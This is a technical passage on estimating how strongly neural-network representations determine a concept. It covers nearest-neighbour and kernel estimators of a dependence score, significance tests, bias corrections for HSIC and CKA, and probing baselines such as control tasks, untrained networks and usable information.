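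The comment on text follows from a result in *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026). If a map never sends two different objects to the same vector, a characteristic kernel on the vectors is also characteristic on the objects. The sentence embeddings should come from a different network than the one under study, because otherwise the score partly measures how strongly that network's representations depend on each other.

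### The nearest-neighbour estimator

For each input i, Deb and colleagues find the k other inputs with the closest representations, N(i). They then replace each of the three average similarities in the definition of η with an estimate:

η̂ = (ŝ_same − ŝ_all) / (ŝ_self − ŝ_all).

- **ŝ_same** = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σ_{j∈N(i)} l(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) is the average similarity between an input's label and its neighbours' labels. The neighbours stand in for inputs with exactly the same representation.
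- **ŝ_all** = Σ_{i≠j} l(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) is the average similarity over all pairs of different inputs.
- **ŝ_self** = (1/n) Σᵢ l(Cᵢ, Cᵢ) is the average similarity of a label to itself, which is 1 for equality and Gaussian kernels.

With an equality kernel, ŝ_same is the share of neighbours with the same label and ŝ_all is the share expected by chance. The score is then neighbour agreement corrected for chance. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 inputs have the concept. Each input shares its label with 499 of the 999 others, so chance agreement is 0.4995. If 90% of nearest neighbours agree, the estimate is

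η̂ = (0.9 − 0.4995) / (1 − 0.4995) = 0.80.

If only 100 of the 1,000 inputs had the concept, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 90% would give 0.445.

With k = 1, neighbour agreement is the accuracy of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest other input. The best possible probe is more accurate, because copying fails whenever exactly one of the two labels is atypical. If the best probe is right 90% of the time everywhere, two neighbours agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Correcting for chance gives 0.64, which equals η for such a probe. If the noise is spread evenly, 90% agreement means the best probe is right about 95% of the time.

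If R and C are independent, the numerator is 0 on average for every k, so about half of the estimates will be slightly negative. It is better to report these as they are, because rounding them up to 0 would bias any average over layers or concepts.

A larger k reduces random variation by averaging over more labels, but it also includes more distant neighbours, whose labels may differ. Huang, Deb and Sen (2020), in *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient*, observed this trade-off in a simulation of the conditional version of η, where one neighbour gave less bias and more variance than two. Deb and colleagues recommend a small k for measuring the strength of dependence and a larger k for testing whether there is any.

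### How many inputs the estimator needs

Deb and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to η for every joint distribution of real vectors when k = 1, ties are broken at random, and the kernel on C is bounded, continuous and characteristic. For larger k, their theorem requires k to grow more slowly than n/log n and the distance between two random representations to have a continuous distribution.

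These theorems don't give a rate of convergence for the estimate. To derive one, Deb and colleagues also assume that the distribution of C changes smoothly with R and that extreme representations are rare. The rate then depends on the intrinsic dimension d of the representations. Roughly, this means that a region of radius t can be covered by at most a constant times (t/r)^d balls of radius r. For example, activations with 4,096 coordinates have intrinsic dimension 10 if they all lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface. In the smoothest case the theorem covers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most of order (k/n)^(1/2) for d below 2 and (k/n)^(1/d) for d above 2. The estimator achieves this rate even when d is unknown.

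For k = 1, the second expression falls very slowly in high dimensions:

| Intrinsic dimension d | n^(−1/d) for 10,000 inputs | n^(−1/d) for 1,000,000 inputs | Inputs needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times as many |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.50 | About a million times as many |

The theorem contains an unknown constant, so these numbers show how slowly the guarantee improves, and the actual error may be much smaller. If the labels don't vary smoothly with the representation, Deb and colleagues expect that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

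The estimate's bias shrinks more slowly than its random variation. For bounded kernels, the random variation shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, but the average estimate may be far from η. A confidence interval based on resampling can therefore be narrow and still miss the true value. The bias is usually downward, because distant neighbours have less similar labels than inputs with the same representation would. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a quarter and a half of the inputs. If the score is still rising at the full sample size, the population value is probably higher.

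### The embedding estimator

Huang and colleagues also developed an estimator that doesn't search for neighbours. It predicts the feature vector of an input's label from the input's representation, in effect by ridge regression, and measures how much of the labels' kernel variance the predictions reproduce. The prediction for a representation r estimates the conditional mean embedding, which is the mean embedding of P(C|R = r). The calculation has four steps:

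1. Compute two n-by-n matrices of similarities, K for the representations and L for the labels.
2. Centre both, K̃ = HKH and L̃ = HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry.
3. Choose a small positive number ε, the regularisation parameter, and compute M = K̃(K̃ + nεI)⁻¹.
4. The estimate is η̃ = tr(M L̃ M) / tr(L̃), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The eigenvectors of K̃ are patterns across the inputs, and those with large eigenvalues λ are the broad patterns, in which many similar inputs behave alike. The matrix M multiplies each pattern by λ/(λ + nε). If nε is 1, a pattern with λ = 9 keeps 81% of its variance, and one with λ = 0.1 keeps less than 1%. This estimate therefore gives more weight to concepts that follow the broad patterns, and it depends on a kernel on R, even though η(C|R) itself has none.

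The estimator is useless without regularisation. If the kernel on R is Gaussian and all representations are different, setting ε to 0 gives a score of exactly 1 for any labels, even random ones. With a positive ε, randomly shuffled labels give an average score of tr(M²)/(n − 1). For 1,000 inputs, if M leaves 50 patterns intact and removes the rest, this average is about 0.05.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of ε on the conditional version of the score, using 1,000 observations in which Y was a rotation in three-dimensional space. When the true score was 1, the estimate rose from 0.43 at ε = 10⁻³ to 0.75 at ε = 10⁻⁹. When the true score was 0, it rose from 0.03 to 0.11 over the same range. No setting brought the estimate close to 1, but the two cases remained easy to tell apart.

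Typical settings for ε and the kernel bandwidth come from small problems. For their own measure and for η, Roudaki and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁴ and a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance between two observations. With that bandwidth, two observations at the median distance have a similarity of exp(−½), about 0.61. For hidden states, it is safer to choose ε and the bandwidth by how well the fitted function predicts labels on held-out inputs. Choosing the settings that give the highest score would bias the score upward.

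The embedding estimator is consistent if ε shrinks to 0 more slowly than n^(−1/2) and a second, hard-to-check condition holds. Every function in the feature space of the kernel on C must have an expected value given R that is, up to a constant, a function in the feature space of the kernel on R. If the kernel on R is Gaussian, its feature space contains only continuous functions. The condition then fails when a concept switches from absent to present at a sharp boundary running through the data, because its probability given R jumps from 0 to 1 there.

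In one simulation, Huang and colleagues drew X and Z uniformly between 0 and 1 and let Y be the fractional part of X + Z, which jumps from 1 to 0 when the sum passes 1. The true conditional score is 1. The nearest-neighbour estimates were very close to 1, but the embedding estimate did not appear to converge to 1.

### Cost and tuning

| | Nearest neighbours | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Distance on R, k | Kernel on R, bandwidth, ε |
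| Time | About k·n·log n in low dimensions | About n³, or n·r² with a rank-r approximation |
| Average for shuffled labels | Exactly 0 | Above 0 |
| Typical error when R determines C | Too low in high dimensions | Too low if ε is large |
| Conditions for consistency | Very weak | Hard to check |

The fast neighbour search uses tree structures, but with thousands of coordinates, comparing all pairs directly is often just as quick. For 10,000 inputs, this means computing 50 million distances, which is easy on modern hardware. The average over all pairs of labels could also take n² steps, but for class labels it can be computed from just the number of inputs in each class. For other kernels, Deb and colleagues suggest averaging over consecutive pairs in a list of the inputs. This takes n steps, but the result depends on the order of the list and varies more.

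The embedding estimator needs about 10¹² operations for 10,000 inputs. At double precision, each matrix takes up 800 megabytes for 10,000 inputs and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Huang and colleagues avoid storing such large matrices by approximating each one with a matrix of much lower rank r. Their R package, KPC, includes both estimators.

The nearest-neighbour estimator is the better default for measuring how far R determines C, because it has fewer settings and its average under shuffling is 0. The embedding estimator can be better at detecting weak dependence. Roudaki and colleagues tested for dependence between 90 audio features of a song and its year of release, using up to 1,500 songs at a time. The embedding estimator detected the dependence more often than the nearest-neighbour estimator with five neighbours. Hidden states usually have far more than 90 coordinates, so it is worth computing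 both and investigating any large disagreement.

### Testing whether the score is above 0

Even if R and C are independent, the estimate is rarely exactly 0. Deb and colleagues prove that, under independence, the numerator of η̂ divided by its estimated standard error has approximately a standard normal distribution in large samples. Their formula for the standard error uses only the neighbour graph and the labels. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects independence if the ratio exceeds 1.645. The approximation holds even if k is chosen using the data, as long as k stays below a fixed power of log n.

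For a yes/no concept present in half the inputs, the standard error under independence lies between √(1/(nk)) and √(2/(nk)). It is larger when more neighbours are mutual, meaning each is among the other's k nearest. With 1,000 inputs and k = 1, the standard error is at most 0.045, so any estimate above 0.074 is significant. With k = 5, the threshold drops to at most 0.033.

A permutation test needs no formula. One shuffles the labels among the inputs B times and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is

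p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B).

For independent inputs, this test keeps to its stated error rate at any sample size. It is also fast, because the neighbours stay the same and only the labels change. HSIC generally requires permutations or other resampling, because its distribution under independence depends on the kernels and the data.

Deb and colleagues developed a rank-based version in 2024 whose distribution under independence is the same for all continuous data, so its significance thresholds can be exact. Vectors have no natural order, so the method matches the n observations to n points spread evenly over a cube, minimising the total squared distance, and uses each observation's matched point as its rank. This makes the test less sensitive to outliers. However, class labels are not continuous, and a few thousand hidden states can't fill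 a cube with a thousand dimensions, so the method is best suited to graded concepts and small groups of neurons.

A significant result only shows that the score is above 0. With enough inputs, even a very weak correlation through a confound is significant. Testing many concepts and layers also produces false positives. If no layer depended on any concept, about 19 of the 384 tests for 12 concepts and 32 layers would still be significant at the 5% level.

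### Tokens from the same text

The results above assume that inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document aren't. They share a topic, author and language, and a language model's activations at each position depend on the preceding tokens.

Taking neighbours from the same document can produce a perfect score even when the labels are random. Suppose 100 documents contribute ten tokens each, and a coin flip decides each document's yes/no label. If the representation identifies the document, every token's nearest neighbour comes from the same document and has the same label, so η̂ is 1, even though the layer would not help predict the label of a new document. Searching for neighbours only in other documents brings the estimate down to around 0. The average ŝ_all should then also leave out pairs from the same document.

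Dependence between tokens in the same document also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. If each document contributes m tokens whose values have correlation c, an average over n tokens is about as precise as an average over n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent tokens. With 200 documents of 50 tokens each and c = 0.2, the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 926 independent ones. If all tokens in a document have the same value, they are equivalent to only 200. The simplest remedy is to use one token per document.

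Otherwise, the resampling should treat documents as units:

- **Permutation test.** If the label belongs to the document, shuffle labels between documents, so that all tokens of a document keep a common label. If each token has its own label, swap whole sequences of labels between documents of equal length.
- **Confidence interval.** Repeatedly draw a random subset of documents without replacement, recompute the score, and rescale the spread to the full number of documents.

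The standard bootstrap, which draws with replacement, badly biases nearest-neighbour estimates. About 63% of the inputs in a bootstrap sample have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the sample. The copy is at distance 0 and has the same label, so with k = 1 the estimate would be about 0.63 even for independent variables. Drawing whole documents with replacement causes the same problem unless the neighbour search excludes copies of the same document.

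Some data form one long sequence, such as a book or the log of an AI agent, so there are no separate documents to shuffle. Diz-Castro and colleagues developed an HSIC test for this case. They assume that the sequence is stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour doesn't change along the way, and that the dependence between distant positions fades. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random multiplier rᵢ for each position from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, such that nearby positions get similar multipliers. The range of this similarity should grow with n, but more slowly than n.
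2. Subtract the average multiplier r̄ and compute HSIC* = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄)·K̃ᵢⱼ·L̃ᵢⱼ.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain the distribution of HSIC* for the given data.
4. Reject independence at the 5% level if the ordinary HSIC is at least as large as the 95th percentile of this distribution.

Because neighbouring positions get similar multipliers, the procedure preserves the dependence along the sequence, which shuffling individual tokens would destroy. Diz-Castro and colleagues prove that the test has the right error rate in large samples and eventually detects any dependence, if the kernels are characteristic. Their assumptions may not hold for a language model, because activations at the start of a text often differ from later ones and an instruction in the first sentence can affect every later position. The theorems also cover only HSIC, so they don't provide a confidence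 interval for η.

### Bias in HSIC and CKA

Many published scores for networks use HSIC or CKA, whose standard estimators are too high in small samples. The standard estimate of HSIC is the average of K̃ᵢⱼ·L̃ᵢⱼ over all n² pairs, including each input paired with itself. An input always resembles itself in both representation and label, so the self-pairs raise the average even if R and C are independent. In that case, the expected value of the estimate is (n − 1)/n² times the product of the two kernel variances.

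For CKA, the average over shuffled labels is

√(D_R · D_C) / (n − 1).

Here D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the effective dimension of a centred similarity matrix with eigenvalues λ. D is 1 for a yes/no label and can be as high as n − 1 for a representation. The next table gives approximate averages for a linear kernel and a layer of 1,000 independent, normally distributed units with equal variance. The correct value is 0 in every cell.

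| Number of inputs | CKA with a random yes/no label | CKA with an unrelated layer of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

The bias is therefore moderate for a single concept and very large for comparisons between layers. It is smaller in real layers because their units are correlated, which lowers the effective dimension. A very narrow Gaussian kernel brings the effective dimension close to its maximum. With a yes/no label and 100 inputs, such a kernel also gives a CKA of about 0.10.

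The correction, which Diz-Castro and colleagues mention as an alternative to the standard estimator, is called U-centring. It sets the diagonal of K to 0 and replaces every other entry with

K*ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (row sum i + column sum j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

L* is computed from L in the same way as K* from K. The corrected HSIC is the sum of K*ᵢⱼ·L*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of different inputs, divided by n(n − 3). If the inputs are sampled independently, its expected value is exactly the population value. Using the corrected HSIC for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula gives a corrected CKA, which averages exactly 0 under shuffling and can be negative. Because the corrected CKA is a ratio, it may still be slightly biased when R and C are dependent.

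Recording only some of a layer's units introduces a second bias, which lowers CKA. With a linear kernel and standardised units, HSIC(R, R) is proportional to the average squared correlation over all pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. These self-pairs have a correlation of 1 and make up a larger share of all pairs when the sample of units is small. Suppose the average squared correlation between different units is 0.01. The average over all pairs is then 0.0101 in a layer of 10,000 units, but 0.0298 in a random sample of 50. Since CKA divides by the square root of HSIC(R, R), a true value of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.29. Averaging only over pairs of different units removes almost all of this bias.

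The nearest-neighbour estimator of η needs no such correction for self-pairs, because an input is never its own neighbour.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can interpret and reproduce a score if its authors report the following:

- the source of the inputs, the number of documents and tokens, the frequency of each label, and how reliable the labels are
- the exact version of the network, the layer, the token position or pooling method, and the scaling of the activations
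- the direction of the score, the kernel on C, and any bandwidth
- the estimator with its distance and k, or its kernel, bandwidth and ε, and how the authors chose these settings
- the score under a few other reasonable settings, and with a quarter and a half of the inputs
- for class labels, neighbour agreement and chance agreement as well as the score
- a confidence interval, the unit of resampling, and whether neighbours could come from the same document
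- for a significance test, what the authors shuffled and how often, and how many layers and concepts they tested in total
- for HSIC and CKA, whether the estimate includes the bias correction, and the average score for shuffled labels
- the code and, if possible, the hidden states and labels

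## Reading a score against baselines

A maximum score is informative only if few representations reach it. But as the first section noted, the population value of η(C|R) can be 1 at every layer, even in a network with random weights. Estimates do vary, but they can't be interpreted without baselines.

### Why the true score is usually 1

Write the input as X and the network's computation up to the chosen layer as g, so that R = g(X). Suppose that the concept is a function of the input, C = f(X), and that g never gives two inputs the same representation. We can then, in principle, recover the input from the representation and work out the concept from there:

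C = f(g⁻¹(R)).

So R determines C, and η(C|R) = 1. It makes no difference to this argument what the network has learned.

If annotators sometimes make mistakes, C is not exactly a function of X. Every layer's score then equals η(C|X), the score of the raw input. For a balanced yes/no concept with a random 10% of the labels flipped, this score is 0.64.

Transformer language models that process text from left to right, the standard design, meet the condition on g. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

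Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw hits with probability 0. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent cannot move the weights into the probability-0 set.

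In tests on real models, no two of 100,000 prompts (about five billion pairs) had the same last-token vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. An algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

The theorem treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat and extends the proof to a model's next-token probabilities, so in theory these also determine every concept that is a function of the prompt.

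In a left-to-right model, a vector in the middle of a text determines only the text up to that point. The vector at "love" is the same in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", although "love" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. So η for part of speech can be below 1 at that position.

### The same argument in probing research

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about mutual information, written I. They proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between representation and concept. Processing cannot add information, so

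I(C; X) ≥ I(C; R) ≥ I(C; g⁻¹(R)) = I(C; X),

and all four quantities are equal. A sentence's representations in BERT, a language model from 2018, therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation.

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, on vectors from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's vector determines the word, so in theory it contains at least as much information as fastText's. But the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages, and in Turkish the shortfall was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. They attributed this to limited training data and called for a formal definition of how easily a probe can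 extract a concept.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the mathematics but rejects the goal. If we replaced every sentence with a unique integer, the integers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but they would be useless. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* makes the same point with an imaginary box that responds to each logic problem with a unique serial number. The serial number determines the solution, but finding the solution from it takes as much work as solving the original problem.

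Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original authors, came to a similar view in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They measure how much a representation improves the predictions of a learner that has seen N labelled examples. This quantity can rise when a network processes its input, and it can be negative. It converges to the mutual information as N grows if the learner's model can express the true relationship.

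They traced it for two grammatical tasks in four languages, from a single training example to the whole dataset. Random word vectors contain the same information as fastText's, but in English the probe needed far more examples to extract it. With very little data, probes predicted grammatical relations less well from the representations of BERT and two related models than with no representation at all, because they overfitted the high-dimensional vectors.

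*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A concept needs fewer bits if a probe can learn it from few examples.

The quantities measured in all these replies depend on the amount of data or the method of extraction. So does the nearest-neighbour estimate of η, although the population value of η does not.

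### The same true score, but estimates of 0.97 and 0.05

Let R be a vector of d independent standard normal coordinates, and let C be whether the first coordinate is positive. R determines C, so η(C|R) = 1 for every d. Suppose we estimate the score from n = 1,000 inputs with one nearest neighbour. Since half of the inputs have the concept, the estimate is about 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that an input and its nearest neighbour differ in C.

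In two dimensions, the approximation has three steps:

1. Where the density of inputs is f, the nearest neighbour is at an average distance of 1/(2√(nf)).
2. It can lie in any direction, so its first coordinate differs by 2/π times that distance on average, or 1/(π√(nf)). Averaged along the boundary between the labels, this is 2/√(πn), or 0.036.
3. The labels differ only if this shift crosses the boundary at 0. The first coordinate has density 1/√(2π), or 0.40, at that point. So q ≈ 0.40 × 0.036 = 0.014, and the estimate is about 0.97.

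In 1,000 dimensions, almost all inputs are about equally far apart:

1. The squared distance from a typical input to another is the sum of 1,000 terms. Its mean is about 2d = 2,000 and its standard deviation about √(6d) = 77.
2. The smallest of 999 such values is typically 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, at about 1,750. The nearest neighbour is therefore only about 6% closer than an average input.
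3. This small difference is spread over all 1,000 coordinates. The correlation between an input's first coordinate and its neighbour's is about 2 × 3.24/√(6d) = 0.084.
4. For two normal variables with correlation r, 1 − 2q = (2/π)·arcsin(r). The estimate is about 0.05.

With 1,000 inputs, an estimate of 0.05 is usually not significantly above 0. Collecting more data would not help, because an estimate of 0.5 would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ inputs.

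Rescaling the first coordinate can change the estimate considerably:

| Dimensions | First coordinate multiplied by | Approximate estimate | Population value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.97 | 1 |

A factor of 10 is enough for the first coordinate to contribute more to the variation in squared distance than the other 999 combined.

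*On a rank-based Azadkia-Chatterjee correlation coefficient* (2024) removes the effect of scale for a close relative of this estimator by using ranks to find neighbours. The rank-based version still estimates the same population value, but using ranks doesn't correct for the number of dimensions. In the example, the 1,000 coordinates already count equally, so the estimate would stay near 0.05.

Real layers are usually less extreme because their activations are correlated, which lowers their intrinsic dimension. *Azadkia-Chatterjee's correlation coefficient adapts to manifold data* (Han and Huang, 2022) explains that the same relative of the estimator also adapts to this lower dimension. If a layer's 1,000 activations all lay on a flat plane containing the concept's direction, the distances would be the same as in the two-dimensional example, and the estimate would again be 0.97.

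### Is the dependence on distance a defect?

The estimate measures how prominently a concept shapes the distances between representations, for a given sample size and distance measure. This makes it a poor test of whether a representation contains the concept, because a low estimate isn't evidence of absence. The dependence on distance is useful for studying how a layer organises its inputs, since the population value can't distinguish one layer from another.

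But the researcher chooses the distance, and the network may not use anything like it. The next layer first computes weighted sums of the activations, and a weighted sum can isolate a single coordinate, however small. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the first coordinate alone determines the concept exactly. So a high estimate is good evidence that a concept is prominent, but a low one doesn't show that the concept is hard for the network to extract.

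A probe trained on the same inputs can tell these cases apart. The simplest linear probe averages the representations with the concept, subtracts the average of those without it, and classifies new inputs by where they fall along the resulting direction. In the 1,000-dimensional example, it compares with the nearest-neighbour estimate as follows:

| Labelled inputs | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Probe's accuracy on new inputs | Probe's Brier skill |
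|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 71% | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 96% | 0.89 |

The skill column assumes that the probe's outputs are converted into well-calibrated probabilities. No probe's expected skill can exceed η, so even the first row shows that the true score is far above 0.05.

When a linear probe does much better than the nearest-neighbour estimate, as here, the concept is easy to read but not prominent. When the nearest-neighbour estimate does much better, this suggests that the concept is arranged nonlinearly. In the earlier example, where texts are emotional if R is −1 or 1 but not if R is 0, the nearest-neighbour estimate is close to 1 and a linear probe has no skill. For a fair comparison, both methods should predict the same held-out inputs from the same training inputs.

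### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect by chance, but not why the real score is higher. For example, representations of the word "walk" tend to be close together, and most of them have the label "verb". A layer that encoded only the identity of each word would therefore score well on parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag for each, so they subtract the probe's accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones and call the difference selectivity.

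They tested English text with 45 tags, using ELMo, an early language model with two layers that take context into account. For comparison, they ran an untrained network of the same type on ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
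| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two rows have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the larger probe could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. Layer 1 is slightly more accurate than layer 2, but the control task shows that layer 2 is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, so its small lead in accuracy may have little to do with grammar.

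Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They argue for using the best probe available, even if it isn't selective. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, show that selectivity and the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues proposed have the same error apart from irrelevant terms. In their experiments, the two criteria largely agree on which probes are good.

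Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang intended it to reflect only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and the control accuracy of all three probing methods dropped substantially.

This dependence is useful for the nearest-neighbour estimate, which involves no trained probe. Two occurrences of the same word always share a random control label, while different words share one only by chance. The control score therefore roughly equals the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour is the same word, as long as no single word is too common. If the search excludes other occurrences of the same word, the control score falls to about 0, and any remaining score on real tags can't come from recognising individual words.

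A control task only rules out memorisation, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A network that recorded only word frequency would still show positive selectivity for parts of speech, because frequency is related to part of speech but not to the control task's random tags.

Control tasks are still used regularly. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech probes. Wang and colleagues used selectivity to track how well a linear probe could decode their concepts at 19 points during training. For concepts that depend on two or three consecutive tokens, they assigned random labels to pairs or triples instead of single words.

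### Untrained networks and input embeddings

In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, probe accuracy on real part-of-speech tags was within 0.9 percentage points of layer 1 and 0.3 of layer 2 when the probe used the untrained network. Random layers can pass on most of the information in the word vectors, and word identity alone is enough to guess most parts of speech. The gap was larger for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, which requires more context. A comparable probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on layer 1.

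This baseline is especially important for η because the population value is usually 1 for both the trained and untrained networks. Any difference between their estimates comes from geometry, and training caused it if all else is the same, including the inputs, the scaling and the number of neighbours. It is best to repeat the untrained run with several random seeds. The experimenter must also decide whether to randomise the input embeddings, the word vectors that enter the first layer. Keeping the trained ones, as Hewitt and Liang did, isolates what the later layers have learned.

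Recent work shows how easily a flexible method can succeed on random weights. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap activations between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that with nonlinear maps, the predictions were right over 80% of the time in randomly initialised models. It also found near-perfect maps in untrained Pythia models for the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. The paper proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect map always exists if it can be arbitrarily complex. The same difficulty arises with η, where an arbitrarily complicated function also counts as full determination.

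Other measurements do pass this test. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) decomposes the input and output of part of a transformer into interpretable features and measures how many input features affect each output feature. The connections between these features were always sparser in trained networks than in copies with re-initialised weights, so this sparsity reflects something the networks learned.

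Input embeddings are a baseline that shows how much of a score was available before the network did any processing. For a part of speech, one would compute η̂ from the word's embedding alone and compare it with η̂ from a later layer. The two estimates have different biases if the vectors differ in intrinsic dimension. The later layer can also score lower, even though it has added information about context, because it encodes many other things.

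### Usable information

Instead of asking what any function could extract from a representation, one can fix a set of allowed probes V in advance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the remaining uncertainty about C as the lowest expected log loss that a probe in V can achieve:

H_V(C|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](C)],

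where f[R](C) is the probability that the probe f assigns to the correct label. If H_V(C) is the lowest loss without access to R, usable information is the reduction

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R).

The set V must include probes that ignore R, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, I_V measures the information a linear probe can extract. In the emotional-text example, R provides all 0.92 bits of information about the label with unrestricted probes, but 0 bits with linear probes.

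Unlike mutual information and the population value of η, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a reader with realistic computing power can identify the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, a network can make a concept linearly readable even if it was not linearly readable in the input.

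It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear prediction with bounded data and weights, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension. The constant in their bound grows with the norm of the vectors, however, which is often larger in wide layers. By comparison, the general guarantee for the nearest-neighbour estimate of η is hardly useful beyond a few dimensions.

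Usable information is in bits, but for class labels we can divide it by H_V(C) to get a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that probes in V can predict the concept with arbitrarily small error, but a score of 0 doesn't imply independence, as the emotional-text example shows. For yes/no concepts, replacing log loss with the Brier score gives the skill of the best probe in V, which can't exceed η. The difference between η and this skill is the part of the dependence that probes in V miss.

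The choice of V is a hypothesis about what counts as readable, so authors should state which V they used and ideally try more than one. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts usable information because it puts many kinds of comparison on a common scale. It also describes a version for single inputs, which is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare representations.

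### Subtracting what a baseline already provides

Subtracting the score of a baseline B, such as the input embeddings, from that of R can be misleading when the two contain different parts of the concept. Hewitt describes a representation that encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way and is 0 for all others. In a four-word example sentence, a probe on the word embeddings gets 75% right and a probe on this representation gets 25%. The difference is −50 points, even though the representation encodes the part of speech in exactly the cases where the embeddings fail.

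Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both sources at once. One probe receives B alone and another receives B and R together, and the improvement is the score. In the example it is 25 points. With log loss, this procedure estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B, R).

They applied it to ELMo with linear probes, using the word embeddings as B. The results for two concepts, in bits, were:

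| Concept | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Simple difference | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | Simple difference | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Grammatical relation | Conditional | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Simple subtraction gives layer 2 a fifth less information about parts of speech than layer 1, but the conditional measure reduces this gap to about a tenth. Much of the apparent loss is therefore information that the embeddings already contained. Simple subtraction also made information about parts of speech appear to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer successor to BERT, but the part that comes from context persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

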